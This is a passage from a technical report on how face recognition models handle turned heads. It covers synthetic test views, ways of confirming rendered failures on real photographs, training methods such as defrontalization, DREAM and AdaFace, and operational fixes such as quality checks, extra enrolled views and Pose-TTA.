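In total, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, or about 4 per 1,000. That is four times the rate from sampling with equal probability, but that sampling found only one failure, so its rate is very uncertain. The search's rate is lower than the 7 per 1,000 from the bell curve. The bell curve was so wide that about a third of its values would fall outside the search's limits unless they were restricted, so it probably produced more extreme faces. Even so, a tester should try wide random sampling before building a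 search program.

The search also tends to get stuck. Most unsuccessful runs ended at the limits of the permitted settings, and Ruiz and colleagues report that this gets worse as the number of settings grows. If all 49 unsuccessful runs for the first network lasted the full 200 iterations, they accounted for 9,800 of the 12,587 iterations, and successful runs averaged only about 55. Stopping earlier and restarting from a different guess would probably save a lot of computing time.

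Failures near the limits may also involve faces that hardly anyone has. If the 30 shape numbers are independent and normally distributed, only about one person in two million has ten or more of them at least two standard deviations from the average.

The failures make some sense, because many of the faces had long noses or tucked-in jaws. Changing one of the shape numbers tucks in the jaw, which is hard to notice from the front but obvious in profile, so the two views look like different people.

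Once the search finds a failure, the tester can change each setting slightly in both directions, then do the same from every new failure. This shows whether the failure is an isolated point or part of a larger region. When Ruiz and colleagues varied only two settings, they found such a region in just one of their networks.

All the pairs in these tests were genuine, so a network that accepted everyone would have passed. The program also changed the person along with the pose, so a failure may be due more to an unusual face than to the angle. To test viewpoint alone, the tester should keep the people fixed and vary only the camera and lighting. That usually leaves few enough settings to cover with a grid.

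### Generated views

Generative software can turn the head in a real photograph and keep the skin and hair realistic. But it has to invent the hidden side of the head, and it may also alter the visible side.

Kang and colleagues edited LFW photographs with a method called pivotal tuning. The software finds the input with which a face generator best reproduces a photograph, adjusts the generator to improve the match, and then changes the input to turn the head. These are AdaFace's results:

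| Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.83% |
| Head turned left, mildest level | 96.82% |
| Head turned left, strongest level | 96.74% |
| Head turned right, mildest level | 96.82% |
| Head turned right, strongest level | 96.69% |
| Age and expression edits, averages over five levels | 96.48–96.71% |

The mildest turn lowered the score by three points, and the strongest lowered it by only about a tenth of a point more. Real head turns instead do little harm at small angles and a lot at large ones. As with the age and expression edits, the editing itself probably accounts for most of the loss. The levels have no values in degrees, so nobody can tell how far the heads turned.

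The other models support this inference. At the mildest left turn, all 19 models lost between 3.00 and 3.18 points, whether they had started at 98.20% or at 99.83%. If the software had altered every face slightly, the weaker models should have lost more. Such similar losses suggest that the same 180 or so of the 6,000 pairs failed for every model, perhaps because the editing went badly wrong on some photographs. Pair-by-pair results would show whether the same pairs failed each time.

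An appendix to the paper argues that the synthetic changes are close to real ones, but it compares them with real photographs only for age. AdaFace scored 96.48% on artificially younger faces and 96.60% on artificially older ones, against 95.50% and 97.00% on real photographs of young and old people. The scores on real photographs for all four models compared are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 pairs. In a test that small, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the age changes are realistic, and they don't show whether the head turns are.

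The sweep still lacks a zero level, the control that every sweep needs, in which the software reconstructs each photograph without turning the head. Suppose the FNMR is 1% on the original photographs, 7% after a zero edit and 9% after a 30-degree turn. The editing then accounts for six of the eight extra percentage points, and the turn for at most two. Without the control, a tester would attribute all eight to the angle. Inspecting the pairs that fail at the zero level will also show whether the software has damaged a few faces badly or many slightly.

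A zero edit can't reveal changes in identity that grow with the angle. *TurboPortrait3D* (2025) presents a system that makes new views of a portrait from a rough 3D avatar and refines them with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Across seven yaws from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, its views matched the person's identity less well as the head turned further from the front. With such images, even a perfect recognition model's response curve would fall with yaw. Choithwani and colleagues avoided generative networks partly because a generator trained mostly on frontal faces can make a recognition model's bias toward frontal faces look stronger than it is.

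Some newer generators use a face recognition network to preserve identity. *SpinMeRound* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates several views of one person and controls identity through Arc2Face, a generator conditioned on ArcFace embeddings. ArcFace may recognize the diffusion model's images more easily than real photographs, so using them to test ArcFace or a similar network could make the test too easy.

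The best check compares each generated view with a true view of the same person from the same angle. *High-Quality 3D Head Reconstruction from Any Single Portrait Image* (2025) does this for ten people with five expressions each, using ArcFace as one of its measures. For a verification test, the recognition model that scores the views should be different from the one under test. It should also compare two real photographs of the person from that angle, because even those don't match perfectly.

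### Confirming a rendered failure on real photographs

Ruiz and colleagues say the most challenging part of this research is confirming simulated failures on real data, and they took a first step towards it. They trained one network on real photographs without heads turned far to the left, another without heads turned far to the right, and a third on all the photographs. Then they had each network compare rendered frontal faces with rendered turned ones. At full profile on the side missing from their training, the first two networks scored 0.18 and 0.16 lower on average than the third, while on frontal faces all three were nearly equal. The rendered tests therefore revealed a weakness that the researchers had deliberately created through their choice of real photographs, but this doesn't show that every failure on rendered faces would also occur on real ones.

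If real photographs from several cameras are available, a tester can begin by checking the renderer against them. The tester renders heads at the same angles and plots the response curves of a few face recognition models on both the photographs and the renders. If the curves fall at very different angles, or rank the models differently, the tester should be very cautious about the rendered results.

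The next step is to test a prediction, written down in advance, on new photographs. For example, suppose that a rendered sweep gives an FNMR of 4% at 40 degrees of yaw and 22% when the head also points 20 degrees downwards. The operator photographs 150 volunteers in both poses, with the same camera and lighting, and compares each picture with a frontal portrait at the usual threshold. The numbers are invented:

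| Result for the 150 volunteers (illustrative) | People |
|---|---|
| Accepted in both poses | 121 |
| Rejected only with yaw and pitch combined | 20 |
| Rejected only with yaw alone | 2 |
| Rejected in both poses | 7 |

The FNMR is 6% with yaw alone and 18% with yaw and pitch combined. The 95% interval for the combined pose is 13% to 25%, which includes the predicted 22%. Of the 22 people whose results differed between the two poses, 20 failed only in the combined pose. If the added pitch made no difference, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 1 in 8,000 for a split at least this uneven, so the operator can treat the failure as real.

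Using existing photographs is cheaper than photographing volunteers, and software can estimate the head angle in each one. But the photographs being compared should have similar sharpness and lighting, and ideally show the same people. The tester also has to choose them by angle, without knowing which ones the system rejects.

Failures that depend on an unusual face are harder to confirm, because a collection of real photographs will almost never contain a close match to a given rendered face. Testing the feature that seems to cause the failure is easier. If recognition fails on profile views of rendered faces with receding jaws, the tester can measure the jaws of real volunteers and check whether recognition in profile fails more often for those whose jaws recede most.

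## Training a model to tolerate pose

A developer whose model fails on turned heads can add turned heads to the training data, correct the embeddings, or change the network's design. On current models, most of these remedies raise accuracy on the usual tests by about a percentage point or less, although one raised accuracy at full profile by almost nine points. Switching to a better general training set has sometimes helped more than methods aimed at pose.

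### Rendering new views of training photographs

*Face-Specific Data Augmentation for Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Masi, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compares the head angles in LFW with those in CASIA-WebFace, a training set of about 495,000 photographs. CASIA-WebFace is far larger but has only slightly more variation in yaw, so collecting more photographs of the same kind doesn't necessarily add side views.

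Their remedy, which they first published in 2016, generates the missing views from photographs already in the set. A program estimates the position and angle of the head in a photograph, lays the photograph over a 3D scan of another person's head, and renders the result at yaws of 0, 22, 40, 55 and 75 degrees. It uses the same ten scans for everyone and picks one at random for each view. If a face is already close to profile, the program renders only near-profile views, because a frontal view would include parts of the face that the photograph doesn't show.

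Rendering is normally slow because the software has to work out which point of the head is visible at each pixel. With fixed heads and angles, it can do this once and store the answers in a table $U$. For pixel $p$ of the new view, $U(p)$ is a point on the head, and the pixel takes its colour from position $q$ in the original photograph:

$$q\sim M\,U(p)$$

Here $M$ is a matrix that describes the camera and the estimated position of the head, and $\sim$ means equal up to a scale factor. Generating each new view takes about as long as an ordinary image warp, so the training program can produce views during training instead of storing millions of extra pictures.

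Masi and colleagues tested the method on IJB-A, in which each side of a comparison is a set of photographs and video frames of one person, many of them near profile. These are the false non-match rates (FNMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%:

| Training photographs | What the researchers added | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, 0.5 million | Nothing | 45.0% |
| CASIA-WebFace, 0.5 million | Rendered views on one head | 32.1% |
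| CASIA-WebFace, 0.5 million | Rendered views on ten heads | 30.8% |
| Combined set, 4 million | Nothing | 15.5% |
| Combined set, 4 million | Random shifts, rotations, scaling and mirroring | 15.3% |
| Combined set, 4 million | Rendered views on ten heads | 10.9% |

Random shifts and rotations made almost no difference, as expected, since changes to a flat image can't show the side of a head. Rendered views removed almost a third of the errors with the larger set. That figure is uncertain because the results for the network without added views had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across the ten parts of the test. On photographs with fewer extreme poses, where the network was already nearly perfect, the rendered views still helped slightly.

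The borrowed heads are a weakness in principle. Masi and colleagues argue that skin texture identifies a person well enough, and that varying the head shape teaches the network to ignore shape. But Banerjee and colleagues found that head shape matters more as the head turns, so a network that ignores it may lose one of the few cues that a profile adds. In this test, using ten heads instead of one lowered the error rate a little, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

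### Turning frontal faces into profiles

Mesec and Jović generated synthetic profiles with a network trained on real ones, a method they call defrontalization. The network takes one half of a frontal face and produces the profile from that side. One part predicts how far each pixel should move, and another generates the final picture. Training penalizes the network when its picture differs from the real profile, either in its pixels or in the features that a separate face recognition network extracts. Without the feature penalty, the network could learn to draw realistic profiles of the wrong person.

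While the ArcFace model trained, the program generated left or right profiles only from faces whose landmarks closely fitted the frontal template, because the generator works best on those faces. The system needs the generator only during training, so verification takes as long as before.

| Test | Without generated profiles | With generated profiles | Difference in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
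| LFW | 99.80% | 99.78% | 1 fewer in 6,000 |
| CFP, frontal pairs | 99.80% | 99.83% | 2 more in 7,000 |
| CALFW, different ages | 96.01% | 96.08% | 4 more in 6,000 |
| AgeDB-30, different ages | 97.92% | 98.02% | 6 more in 6,000 |
| CFP-FP, frontal against profile | 97.90% | 98.11% | 15 more in 7,000 |
| CPLFW, different poses | 92.66% | 92.97% | 18 more in 6,000 |

The loss on LFW is a single pair, which is no evidence of a real drop in accuracy. The largest gains are on the two sets with turned heads, but even a gain of 18 pairs could be chance. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 18 is convincing only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 80 pairs, and the paper doesn't report that number. Two networks trained from different random starting values would also disagree on some pairs.

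The Multi-PIE photographs show a clearer effect, which grows with yaw. These are the shares that each network matched to the right person:

| Yaw | Without generated profiles | With generated profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 100% | 100% |
| 60° | 99.5% | 99.83% |
| 75° | 95.64% | 97.0% |
| 90° | 70.03% | 78.6% |

At 45 degrees the test is too easy to show any improvement. A border gate with a strict threshold might still benefit from this method at that angle, but nobody has measured whether it does.

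### Correcting the embedding

Cao and colleagues left the photographs alone and corrected the embedding instead. Their method, deep residual equivariant mapping (DREAM), turns the embedding $\phi(x)$ of a photograph $x$ into

$$\phi(x)+Y(x)\,R(\phi(x))$$

Here $R$ is a small two-layer network that computes a correction from the embedding, and $Y$ is a number that grows with yaw. The researchers trained $R$ on frontal and profile photographs of the same people, minimising the squared distance between the corrected profile embedding and the frontal one.

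Software estimates the yaw $y$, in radians, from 21 landmarks and converts it into

$$Y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4y/\pi-1)}}$$

According to the text of the paper, $Y$ is 0 for a frontal face and quickly reaches 1 beyond 45 degrees. The printed formula instead gives 0.27 for a frontal face, 0.50 at 45 degrees and 0.73 at 90. Anyone who reimplements the method should check which version the code uses, because the scaling matters. In one test, applying the full correction to every face gave an equal error rate of 9.31%, against 8.45% with the scaled correction. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the FNMR and the FMR are the same.)

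A developer can attach the correction to a finished network or train the two together. These are equal error rates on CFP for a network called ResNet-18:

| Version | Frontal against profile | Frontal against frontal |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.40% | 2.66% |
| Correction attached to the finished network | 7.71% | 2.69% |
| Network and correction trained together | 7.63% | 2.00% |
| Trained together, then correction retrained on frontal-profile pairs | 7.03% | 2.00% |

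The second row best isolates the correction's effect, because nothing else changed. The correction removed 8% of the errors on profiles and barely affected results on frontal faces. Training everything together also removed a quarter of the errors on frontal pairs. A correction for yaw should hardly affect those, so part of the overall gain probably comes from the retraining. The correction adds 0.3% to the size of ResNet-18 and 1.6% to its running time.

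Cao and colleagues also mapped error rates against the yaw of the face in each of the two photographs. False matches occurred mainly when both faces were near profile, and false non-matches when one was frontal and the other near profile. The correction reduced both kinds of error. The paper shows the results by angle only as heatmaps at the equal-error threshold, which is much looser than an operator would use, so there is no usable figure for the gain at 45 or 90 degrees.

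Stanishev, Lu and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization*, developed the idea further. They replaced the single number for yaw with the full output $\theta(x)$ of a head-pose network, which also reflects pitch and roll:

$$\phi(x)+T_1(\phi(x))\odot P_1(\theta(x))+T_2(\phi(x))\odot P_2(\theta(x))$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ compute corrections, $P_1$ and $P_2$ turn the pose information into scaling factors, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each number in the embedding therefore gets its own scaling.

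They first trained the whole system on 5.1 million real photographs and 532,244 synthetic ones in varied poses. Then they froze the embedding network and tuned only the correction, using pairs of a real frontal photograph and a synthetic view turned by 40 to 90 degrees. An extra module learned which entries of the embedding should count most in this tuning. The researchers added these parts one at a time:

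| Training | CPLFW | CFP-FP | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 92.75% | 98.43% | 99.75% |
| With synthetic poses | 93.37% | 98.48% | 99.75% |
| With the correction | 93.58% | 98.60% | 99.82% |
| With tuning on pairs | 93.75% | 98.64% | 99.83% |
| With the weighting module | 93.83% | 98.67% | 99.83% |

More than half of the gain on CPLFW came from adding synthetic photographs to ordinary training, before any correction. The weighting module contributed 0.08 points, or about five pairs. Accuracy on LFW did not fall. In use, the system must run the head-pose network on every photograph, and the paper does not report how long this takes.

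Stanishev and colleagues report higher scores than five earlier pose methods on both sets with turned heads, but much of the lead came from a stronger baseline network. That network scored 98.43% on CFP-FP without any pose method. The four earlier methods with results on that set scored between 96.93% and 97.89%, including a reproduction of DREAM at 97.60%.

Corrections of this kind can also use only the information in the embedding, however much they are tuned. If a network gives the profiles of two people nearly the same embedding, the correction will shift both by nearly the same amount and leave them just as hard to tell apart.

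### Making the network less dependent on alignment

The vision transformer in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* uses landmark positions when it weighs how much patch $j$ of the picture should influence patch $i$. The weight depends on

$$e_{ij}=\frac{Q_i\cdot K_j+B_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $Q_i$ and $K_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the two patches, and $B_{ij}$ depends on their positions. In older designs, $B_{ij}$ reflects only the distance and direction from one patch to the other. If the face is smaller or off-centre, the same value then connects different parts of it. The new design also uses the position of patch $i$ relative to the eyes, nose and mouth corners, so the network can treat a patch just below the left eye in much the same way wherever that eye is.

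To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on aligned faces and then gave them both aligned faces and raw crops from a face detector:

| Test | Plain transformer | With landmark positions |
|---|---|---|
| CFP-FP accuracy, aligned | 96.11% | 96.60% |
| CFP-FP accuracy, not aligned | 72.81% | 93.56% |
| IJB-C FNMR at an FMR of 0.01%, aligned | 7.78% | 5.80% |
| IJB-C FNMR at an FMR of 0.01%, not aligned | 78.38% | 8.15% |

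These results mainly show tolerance of scale, shift and rotation within the image plane, although the paper's abstract also mentions resilience to changes of pose. Alignment does not reduce the large differences in yaw between the frontal-profile pairs, and on aligned faces the landmark positions added only half a point. In a larger transformer trained on WebFace4M, a set of 4.2 million photographs, they added 0.07 points. Landmark positions will probably help with turned heads mainly where the turn has spoiled the alignment.

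The design increases the number of calculations in the larger transformer by only 0.3%. But when the time to find landmarks is included, the network's speed fell by 24%, from 644 images per second to 489.

### Crops, blur and unrecognizable faces

Developers of general image classifiers routinely train on randomly cropped, blurred and recoloured pictures. Face recognition developers have used these changes sparingly, because blurring may make two people impossible to tell apart, while a blurred car still looks different from a blurred dog.

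Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) explain in *AdaFace* how augmentation can harm training. If it removes everything that identifies a person, the network is still trained to output the right name, and it can reduce its loss only by using something else, such as the colour of the clothes or the resolution of the picture. Random erasing carries the same risk when the erased area covers most of the face.

AdaFace reduces the problem by adjusting the training loss to the quality of each image. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding, which the cosine score ignores. In a sample of 1,534 training images, the correlation between this length and a standard quality score was 0.52, so it is a rough guide. The method converts the length into a number $q$ that is 0 for an average image and reaches its limits of -1 and 1 about three standard deviations away. In the ArcFace loss, it then replaces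 $\cos(\theta_y+m)$ with

$$\cos(\theta_y-mq)-m(q+1)$$

With $q=-1$ this is the ArcFace margin, and with $q=0$ it is the CosFace margin. The influence of an image on the network depends on how wrong the current answer is, multiplied by the factor $\sin(\theta_y-mq)/\sin\theta_y$. For $m=0.4$, the value that Kim and colleagues chose, the factor works out as follows:

| Estimated quality | Image 40° from its own centre | Image 80° from its own centre |
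|---|---|---|
| Lowest, $q=-1$ | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Average, $q=0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest, $q=1$ | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Among the poorest images, the factor is lower for difficult images, many of which may be unrecognizable, than for easy ones. Among the sharpest, it is almost twice as high for difficult images as for easy ones. AdaFace shifts the emphasis between images without discarding any. It uses embedding length as its measure of image quality, so a clear profile should benefit if its embedding is long. If profiles tend to have short embeddings, AdaFace will treat some clear ones as poor images.

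Kim and colleagues tested whether AdaFace makes generic image changes useful in training. They randomly blanked everything outside a rectangle, shrank and re-enlarged the picture, or altered its colours. They compared AdaFace with CurricularFace, which increasingly emphasises difficult images as training goes on.

| Method | Probability of each change | Mean accuracy on five ordinary test sets | Mean identification score on surveillance video |
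|---|---|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 0% | 96.85% | 41.00% |
| CurricularFace | 20% | 96.75% | 40.84% |
| CurricularFace | 30% | 96.59% | 40.58% |
| AdaFace | 0% | 96.72% | 40.95% |
| AdaFace | 20% | 96.88% | 41.82% |
| AdaFace | 30% | 96.78% | 41.93% |

Without the changes, AdaFace was no better than CurricularFace. With them, AdaFace gained almost a point on surveillance video, while CurricularFace lost a little on both measures. This fits the explanation, but the differences are small and the comparison did not include ArcFace.

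A sweep can help a developer decide how much to degrade training images. Levels of blur or erasing at which the current model still recognises most people are fairly safe to add to training. Beyond the level at which nearly every pair fails, the model may learn the wrong thing from many of the images. Suri, Agarwal and colleagues look for a similar balance in *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (2026), using synthetic faces that they make harder through low resolution, occlusion and masks. They report better results than their baselines on several test sets.

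### Better data without a pose method

The AdaFace tests also show how much the choice of training set matters. An ArcFace model trained on the 5.8 million photographs of MS1MV2 scored 98.27% on CFP-FP and 92.08% on CPLFW. One trained on WebFace4M, a smaller set, scored 99.19% and 94.35%. The gain of 2.27 points on CPLFW is twice what Stanishev and colleagues achieved by combining synthetic poses with a correction. The two ArcFace models may differ in other training details, so the data may not explain the whole gain.

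Cao and colleagues' results on IJB-A support the same conclusion. At an FMR of 0.1%, their correction lowered the FNMR of ResNet-18 from 34.4% to 28.8%. Training the same network on the full MS-Celeb-1M collection, instead of a subset of about 700,000 photographs, lowered it to 16.4% without any correction. Adding the correction to that network lowered the FNMR further, to 13.2%, so the two remedies can complement each other.

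Pose-specific training has produced little comparable evidence in the past year. Ashkeyev (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, trained one network both to identify people and to locate their facial landmarks. He tested it on his own adaptation of CPLFW, so his results can't be compared directly with others. A stronger recent result comes from ordinary training, with no method aimed at pose. *DenseFace* (2026) lists 99.13% on CFP-FP and 94.30% on CPLFW for a 100-layer AdaFace model trained on WebFace12M. Both scores are higher than those of Stanishev and colleagues, who used a 50-layer network. A new pose method should therefore improve on a model like the 100-layer AdaFace, not just on an older baseline.

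### Whether the fix carries over to other changes

When a sweep shows that a model fails at a particular angle, the obvious response is to train on that angle. Doing so can also improve accuracy at nearby angles. Mesec and Jović's generated profiles were all at 90 degrees, yet accuracy also rose at 60 and 75. This could save a lot of work, because collecting photographs in many poses is expensive and slow, as Ung, Mantini and Shah (2025) point out in *Minimizing Number of Distinct Poses for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*.

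There is much less evidence that the benefit extends to other kinds of change. Random shifts and rotations in training gave almost no improvement on the turned heads of IJB-A, and using landmark positions in a transformer helped far more with badly aligned faces than with aligned profiles. In fine-tuning experiments by Leroy and colleagues, the model trained on the attribute being tested also did better. Ruiz and colleagues left one side out of the training photographs and found that even the direction of a turn can matter.

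Fixing one weakness does not have to harm a model's performance elsewhere. Narayan and Patel trained their FaceMoE networks for low-resolution faces and kept results on IJB-B and IJB-C comparable to the baseline. But none of these experiments retrained a model on one change it had failed on and then repeated a full sweep of blur, erasing, rotation, yaw and pitch, so the side effects of such retraining are mostly unknown.

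After retraining, a developer should choose a new threshold and repeat the entire sweep on new people, even for changes that the old model passed. If the training views came from a renderer or generator, the test should use real photographs or different software. Otherwise the model may pass because it has learned the quirks of that software. The test should also include impostor pairs with both heads turned, since training that pulls profiles towards frontal faces could also bring strangers closer together.

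### Comparing the methods

Only defrontalization has published accuracy figures by angle. The other entries for frontal faces come from different tests, so they show whether a method clearly reduced accuracy on them but don't rank the methods.

| Method | Extra data for training | Extra work in use | Gain at 45° | Gain at 90° | Effect on frontal faces or ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
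| Rendered views | Ten 3D head scans | None | Not reported | Not reported | Slight gain |
| Defrontalization | Frontal-profile pairs of about 50,000 people, or the published generator | None | None, already 100% | 8.6 points | One more error in 6,000 LFW pairs |
| DREAM, attached to a finished network | Frontal-profile pairs | 1.6% more time, plus 21 landmarks | Not reported as a number | Not reported as a number | Equal error rate up from 2.66% to 2.69% |
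| Feature-space frontalization | 532,244 synthetic photographs | A head-pose network, time not reported | Not reported | Not reported | LFW up by 0.08 points |
| Landmark positions in a transformer | Five landmarks per face | 24% fewer images per second in the larger network | Not reported | Not reported | Little change on aligned faces |
| AdaFace with generic changes | None | None | Not reported | Not reported | Mean of five test sets up by 0.16 points |

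A good general training set and AdaFace are sensible first steps for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, because neither slows the finished system. Synthetic profile images are worth adding if the cameras will often capture people from the side. DREAM is the only method here that can improve an existing network without retraining it.

Retraining a model that is already in use also means reprocessing every enrolled person's photograph, because embeddings from the old and new networks are not comparable. This is impossible if the system kept only the embeddings. Operators of commercial systems usually can't retrain the model, but they may be able to enrol more views of each person. In *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026), adding one side view per person raised accuracy at 45 degrees from 59% to 100% without retraining.

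## Reducing pose errors without retraining

An operator who can't change the model can still change the photographs that reach it, the images on file and the rule for deciding whether a score counts as a match. Better photographs and extra views should come first, because they add information about the face. Software that redraws a turned head only estimates what the photograph doesn't show, and lowering the match threshold provides no new information.

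### Better photographs

Moving the camera is often the cheapest fix. A camera at face height removes most of the pitch, and a screen beside the lens gives people a reason to look towards it. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, tested 36 algorithms, mostly on video of people who paid no attention to the cameras. They conclude that recognition essentially works only where the camera gets a clear view of a sufficiently frontal face, assuming the reference picture is frontal. Extra cameras help, but they will still miss a frontal view of some people, such as those looking at their phones.

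Official portraits must meet stricter rules. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at its external borders, requires portraits to follow the frontal image type in an ISO/IEC standard. Nobody holds their head at exactly 0 degrees of yaw, pitch and roll, so cameras must allow some deviation, such as the 5 to 8 degrees in Grother's "capture envelope".

Software can check the pose when a photograph is taken and ask for another if needed. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* comes from the project that produced OFIQ, free quality-checking software from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The project also contributed to the revision of ISO/IEC 29794-5, the standard for measuring face image quality. The standard's 2022 draft did not yet define how to convert head angles into a quality score, but an operator can set limits on the angles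 directly.

Those limits have to allow for errors in the estimated angles. One of the more accurate methods in the 2022 survey had a mean error of 3.92 degrees on one test set and 4.64 on another. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, which corresponds to a mean error of 4. A yaw limit of 5 degrees would then turn away 32% of people who look straight at the camera, and accept 16% of those who have turned by 10 degrees. A limit of 15 degrees would turn away only 0.3% of the first group and still catch nearly everyone who has turned by 30. (Errors on nearly frontal faces may be smaller than these averages, because the test sets include large head turns.)

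### Whether a quality check helps

An error-versus-discard curve shows whether a check picks out the photographs that cause errors. The tester gives each genuine pair the quality score of its worse image, discards the lowest-scoring pairs, and recalculates the false non-match rate (FNMR) of the rest at the same threshold. Repeating this with more and more discards produces the curve. In this invented example, the system rejects 400 of 10,000 genuine pairs before any discards:

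| Pairs discarded (illustrative) | FNMR of the rest, pose check | FNMR of the rest, perfect check | FNMR of the rest, random discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 0% | 4.0% |

The pose check is useful up to about 5%, where it has removed 200 of the 400 failures. Going to 10% means asking another 500 people for a new photograph to avoid 40 more failures. A curve that stays flat, like the one Kabbani and colleagues found for lens distortion, means the check measures something that hardly affects recognition.

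The curve doesn't show what happens to the people whose pairs are discarded. At a 5% discard rate, the check stops 500 people, 300 of whom would have passed without it. If 95% of the 500 match with their second photograph, 25 still fail, and total failures drop from 400 to 225. But a second photograph won't help if the camera is causing the problem. A fixed camera sees very tall people from below and wheelchair users from above, so a strict pitch limit may stop them every time. Some people can't hold their head straight. The operator should record who gets stopped repeatedly, adjust the camera where possible, and provide another way to prove identity.

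### Several views of each person

If the cameras will often see people from the side, the operator can enrol side views as well as a portrait. This worked well at 45 degrees in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*. Grother and colleagues also tested adding non-frontal pictures, but with algorithms from 2015, so the size of the effect could be quite different today. They found that high accuracy on video requires small galleries of carefully maintained images, which is a good reason not to enrol every available picture.

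Extra views can increase false matches. If the system compares a new photograph with $k$ enrolled views and keeps the highest score, a stranger gets $k$ chances to match. For independent comparisons with a false match rate (FMR) of $f$ each, the overall rate is

$$1-(1-f)^k\approx kf$$

If each comparison has an FMR of 0.1% and errors are independent, comparing a face against five views of another person gives a combined FMR of about 0.5%. The real increase is usually smaller because views of one person resemble each other. It could be larger if the added views are profiles, since Cao and colleagues found that false matches occurred mainly when both faces were near profile.

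The remedy is to recalibrate the threshold using impostor pairs that go through the same procedure. Suppose impostor scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.06. For an FMR of 0.1%, one view then needs a threshold of 0.19, and five independent views need 0.21. The side views are worth having if they raise the scores of turned faces by clearly more than 0.02.

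The system can estimate the yaw of the new photograph and compare the photograph only with the enrolled view closest in angle, instead of comparing it with all five views and keeping the highest score. A stranger then has one chance of being falsely matched instead of five. Averaging the enrolled embeddings also leaves a single comparison, but the average may match a new profile photograph less well than a separate enrolled profile view would.

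### Several frames from a video

A video often contains a moment when the person faces the camera. The simplest method is to pick the sharp frames with the smallest yaw. The system can then average their embeddings and compare the result with the portrait. Using the highest score from all the frames instead would give strangers more chances to match falsely.

Averaging mainly removes random errors, such as those from noise, and neighbouring frames share many of their errors. If the errors of any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average of $N$ frames, as a share of the variance for one frame, is

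$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}$$

If the errors in different frames have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five frames removes 40% of the variance and averaging thirty removes only 48%. A few frames spread over several seconds are therefore better than a long burst. If the head is turned by 60 degrees in every frame, averaging cannot recover the missing front view.

### Redrawing the face

Frontalization software tries to turn a face to the front before the recognition model processes it. Older methods find landmarks, fit a general 3D head to them and copy the visible pixels onto a frontal view. They can fill the hidden side by mirroring the visible one.

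Banerjee, Brogan and colleagues (2016), in *To Frontalize or Not To Frontalize*, compared frontalization with simple alignment. They trained copies of the VGG-Face network on photographs prepared in different ways, then tested the copies on videos of people performing everyday actions. When they aligned the test videos but did not frontalize them, the network trained on aligned photographs beat every network trained on frontalized ones. When they frontalized the test videos too, the network trained on frontalized photographs did no better than the one trained on aligned photographs.

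Of 1,401 handheld videos, 1,378 had usable face detections, but only 1,074 produced even one frontalized frame of good enough quality. A working system would need a fallback for the people in the other videos. Appearance was a poor guide to recognition performance, since the method with the most natural-looking faces gave the worst recognition results of the frontalization methods.

Newer generative networks produce much more convincing pictures, but they still have to fill in the hidden side of the face. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* warns that they base it on the faces in their training data, so the result may not resemble the person. This can reduce the similarity between two photos of the same person, and may increase it between strangers if the network gives both the same typical cheek and jaw.

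Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition*, do the opposite and turn the more frontal face to match the other one. Their method, Pose-TTA, first estimates the yaw in both photographs. If the two heads face opposite ways, it mirrors the more frontal photograph. A generator called LivePortrait then redraws that face in the pose of the other photograph, without copying the expression. The recognition model computes four embeddings for this person, from the original photograph, its mirror image, the redrawn face and the mirror image of that. The system combines them as

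$$0.75\,(e_{\text{original}}+e_{\text{mirrored}})+0.25\,(e_{\text{redrawn}}+e_{\text{redrawn, mirrored}})$$

and compares the result with the other person's embedding, which comes from only the real photograph and its mirror image. The weights matter, as these accuracies for a small AdaFace model show:

| Pictures in the combined embedding | CPLFW | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 87.00% | 94.81% |
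| Real 0.75, redrawn 0.25 | 87.87% | 95.34% |
| Real 0.50, redrawn 0.50 | 87.88% | 94.84% |
| Redrawn only | 85.77% | 90.07% |
| Frontalized pictures instead of Pose-TTA | 86.83% | 94.41% |

The redrawn face helps only when used alongside the real photograph. Using it alone lowers accuracy on frontal-profile pairs by almost five points. Frontalization classifies slightly fewer pairs correctly than no correction does, with 10 fewer out of 6,000 on CPLFW and 28 fewer out of 7,000 on CFP-FP.

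Across 14 models, Pose-TTA raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 points on CPLFW and 0.19 on CFP-FP. Two models trained only on synthetic faces gained the most, and without them the averages are 0.53 and 0.10. The largest AdaFace model, trained on WebFace12M, rose from 94.57% to 95.40% on CPLFW but didn't improve on CFP-FP, where it already scored 99.24%. These gains are useful for a method that needs no retraining, but they come from thresholds tuned for accuracy, and Jung and colleagues don't report false matches at a strict threshold. Giving two strangers the same pose could raise their similarity score, so the operator has to recalculate the threshold with redrawn impostor pairs.

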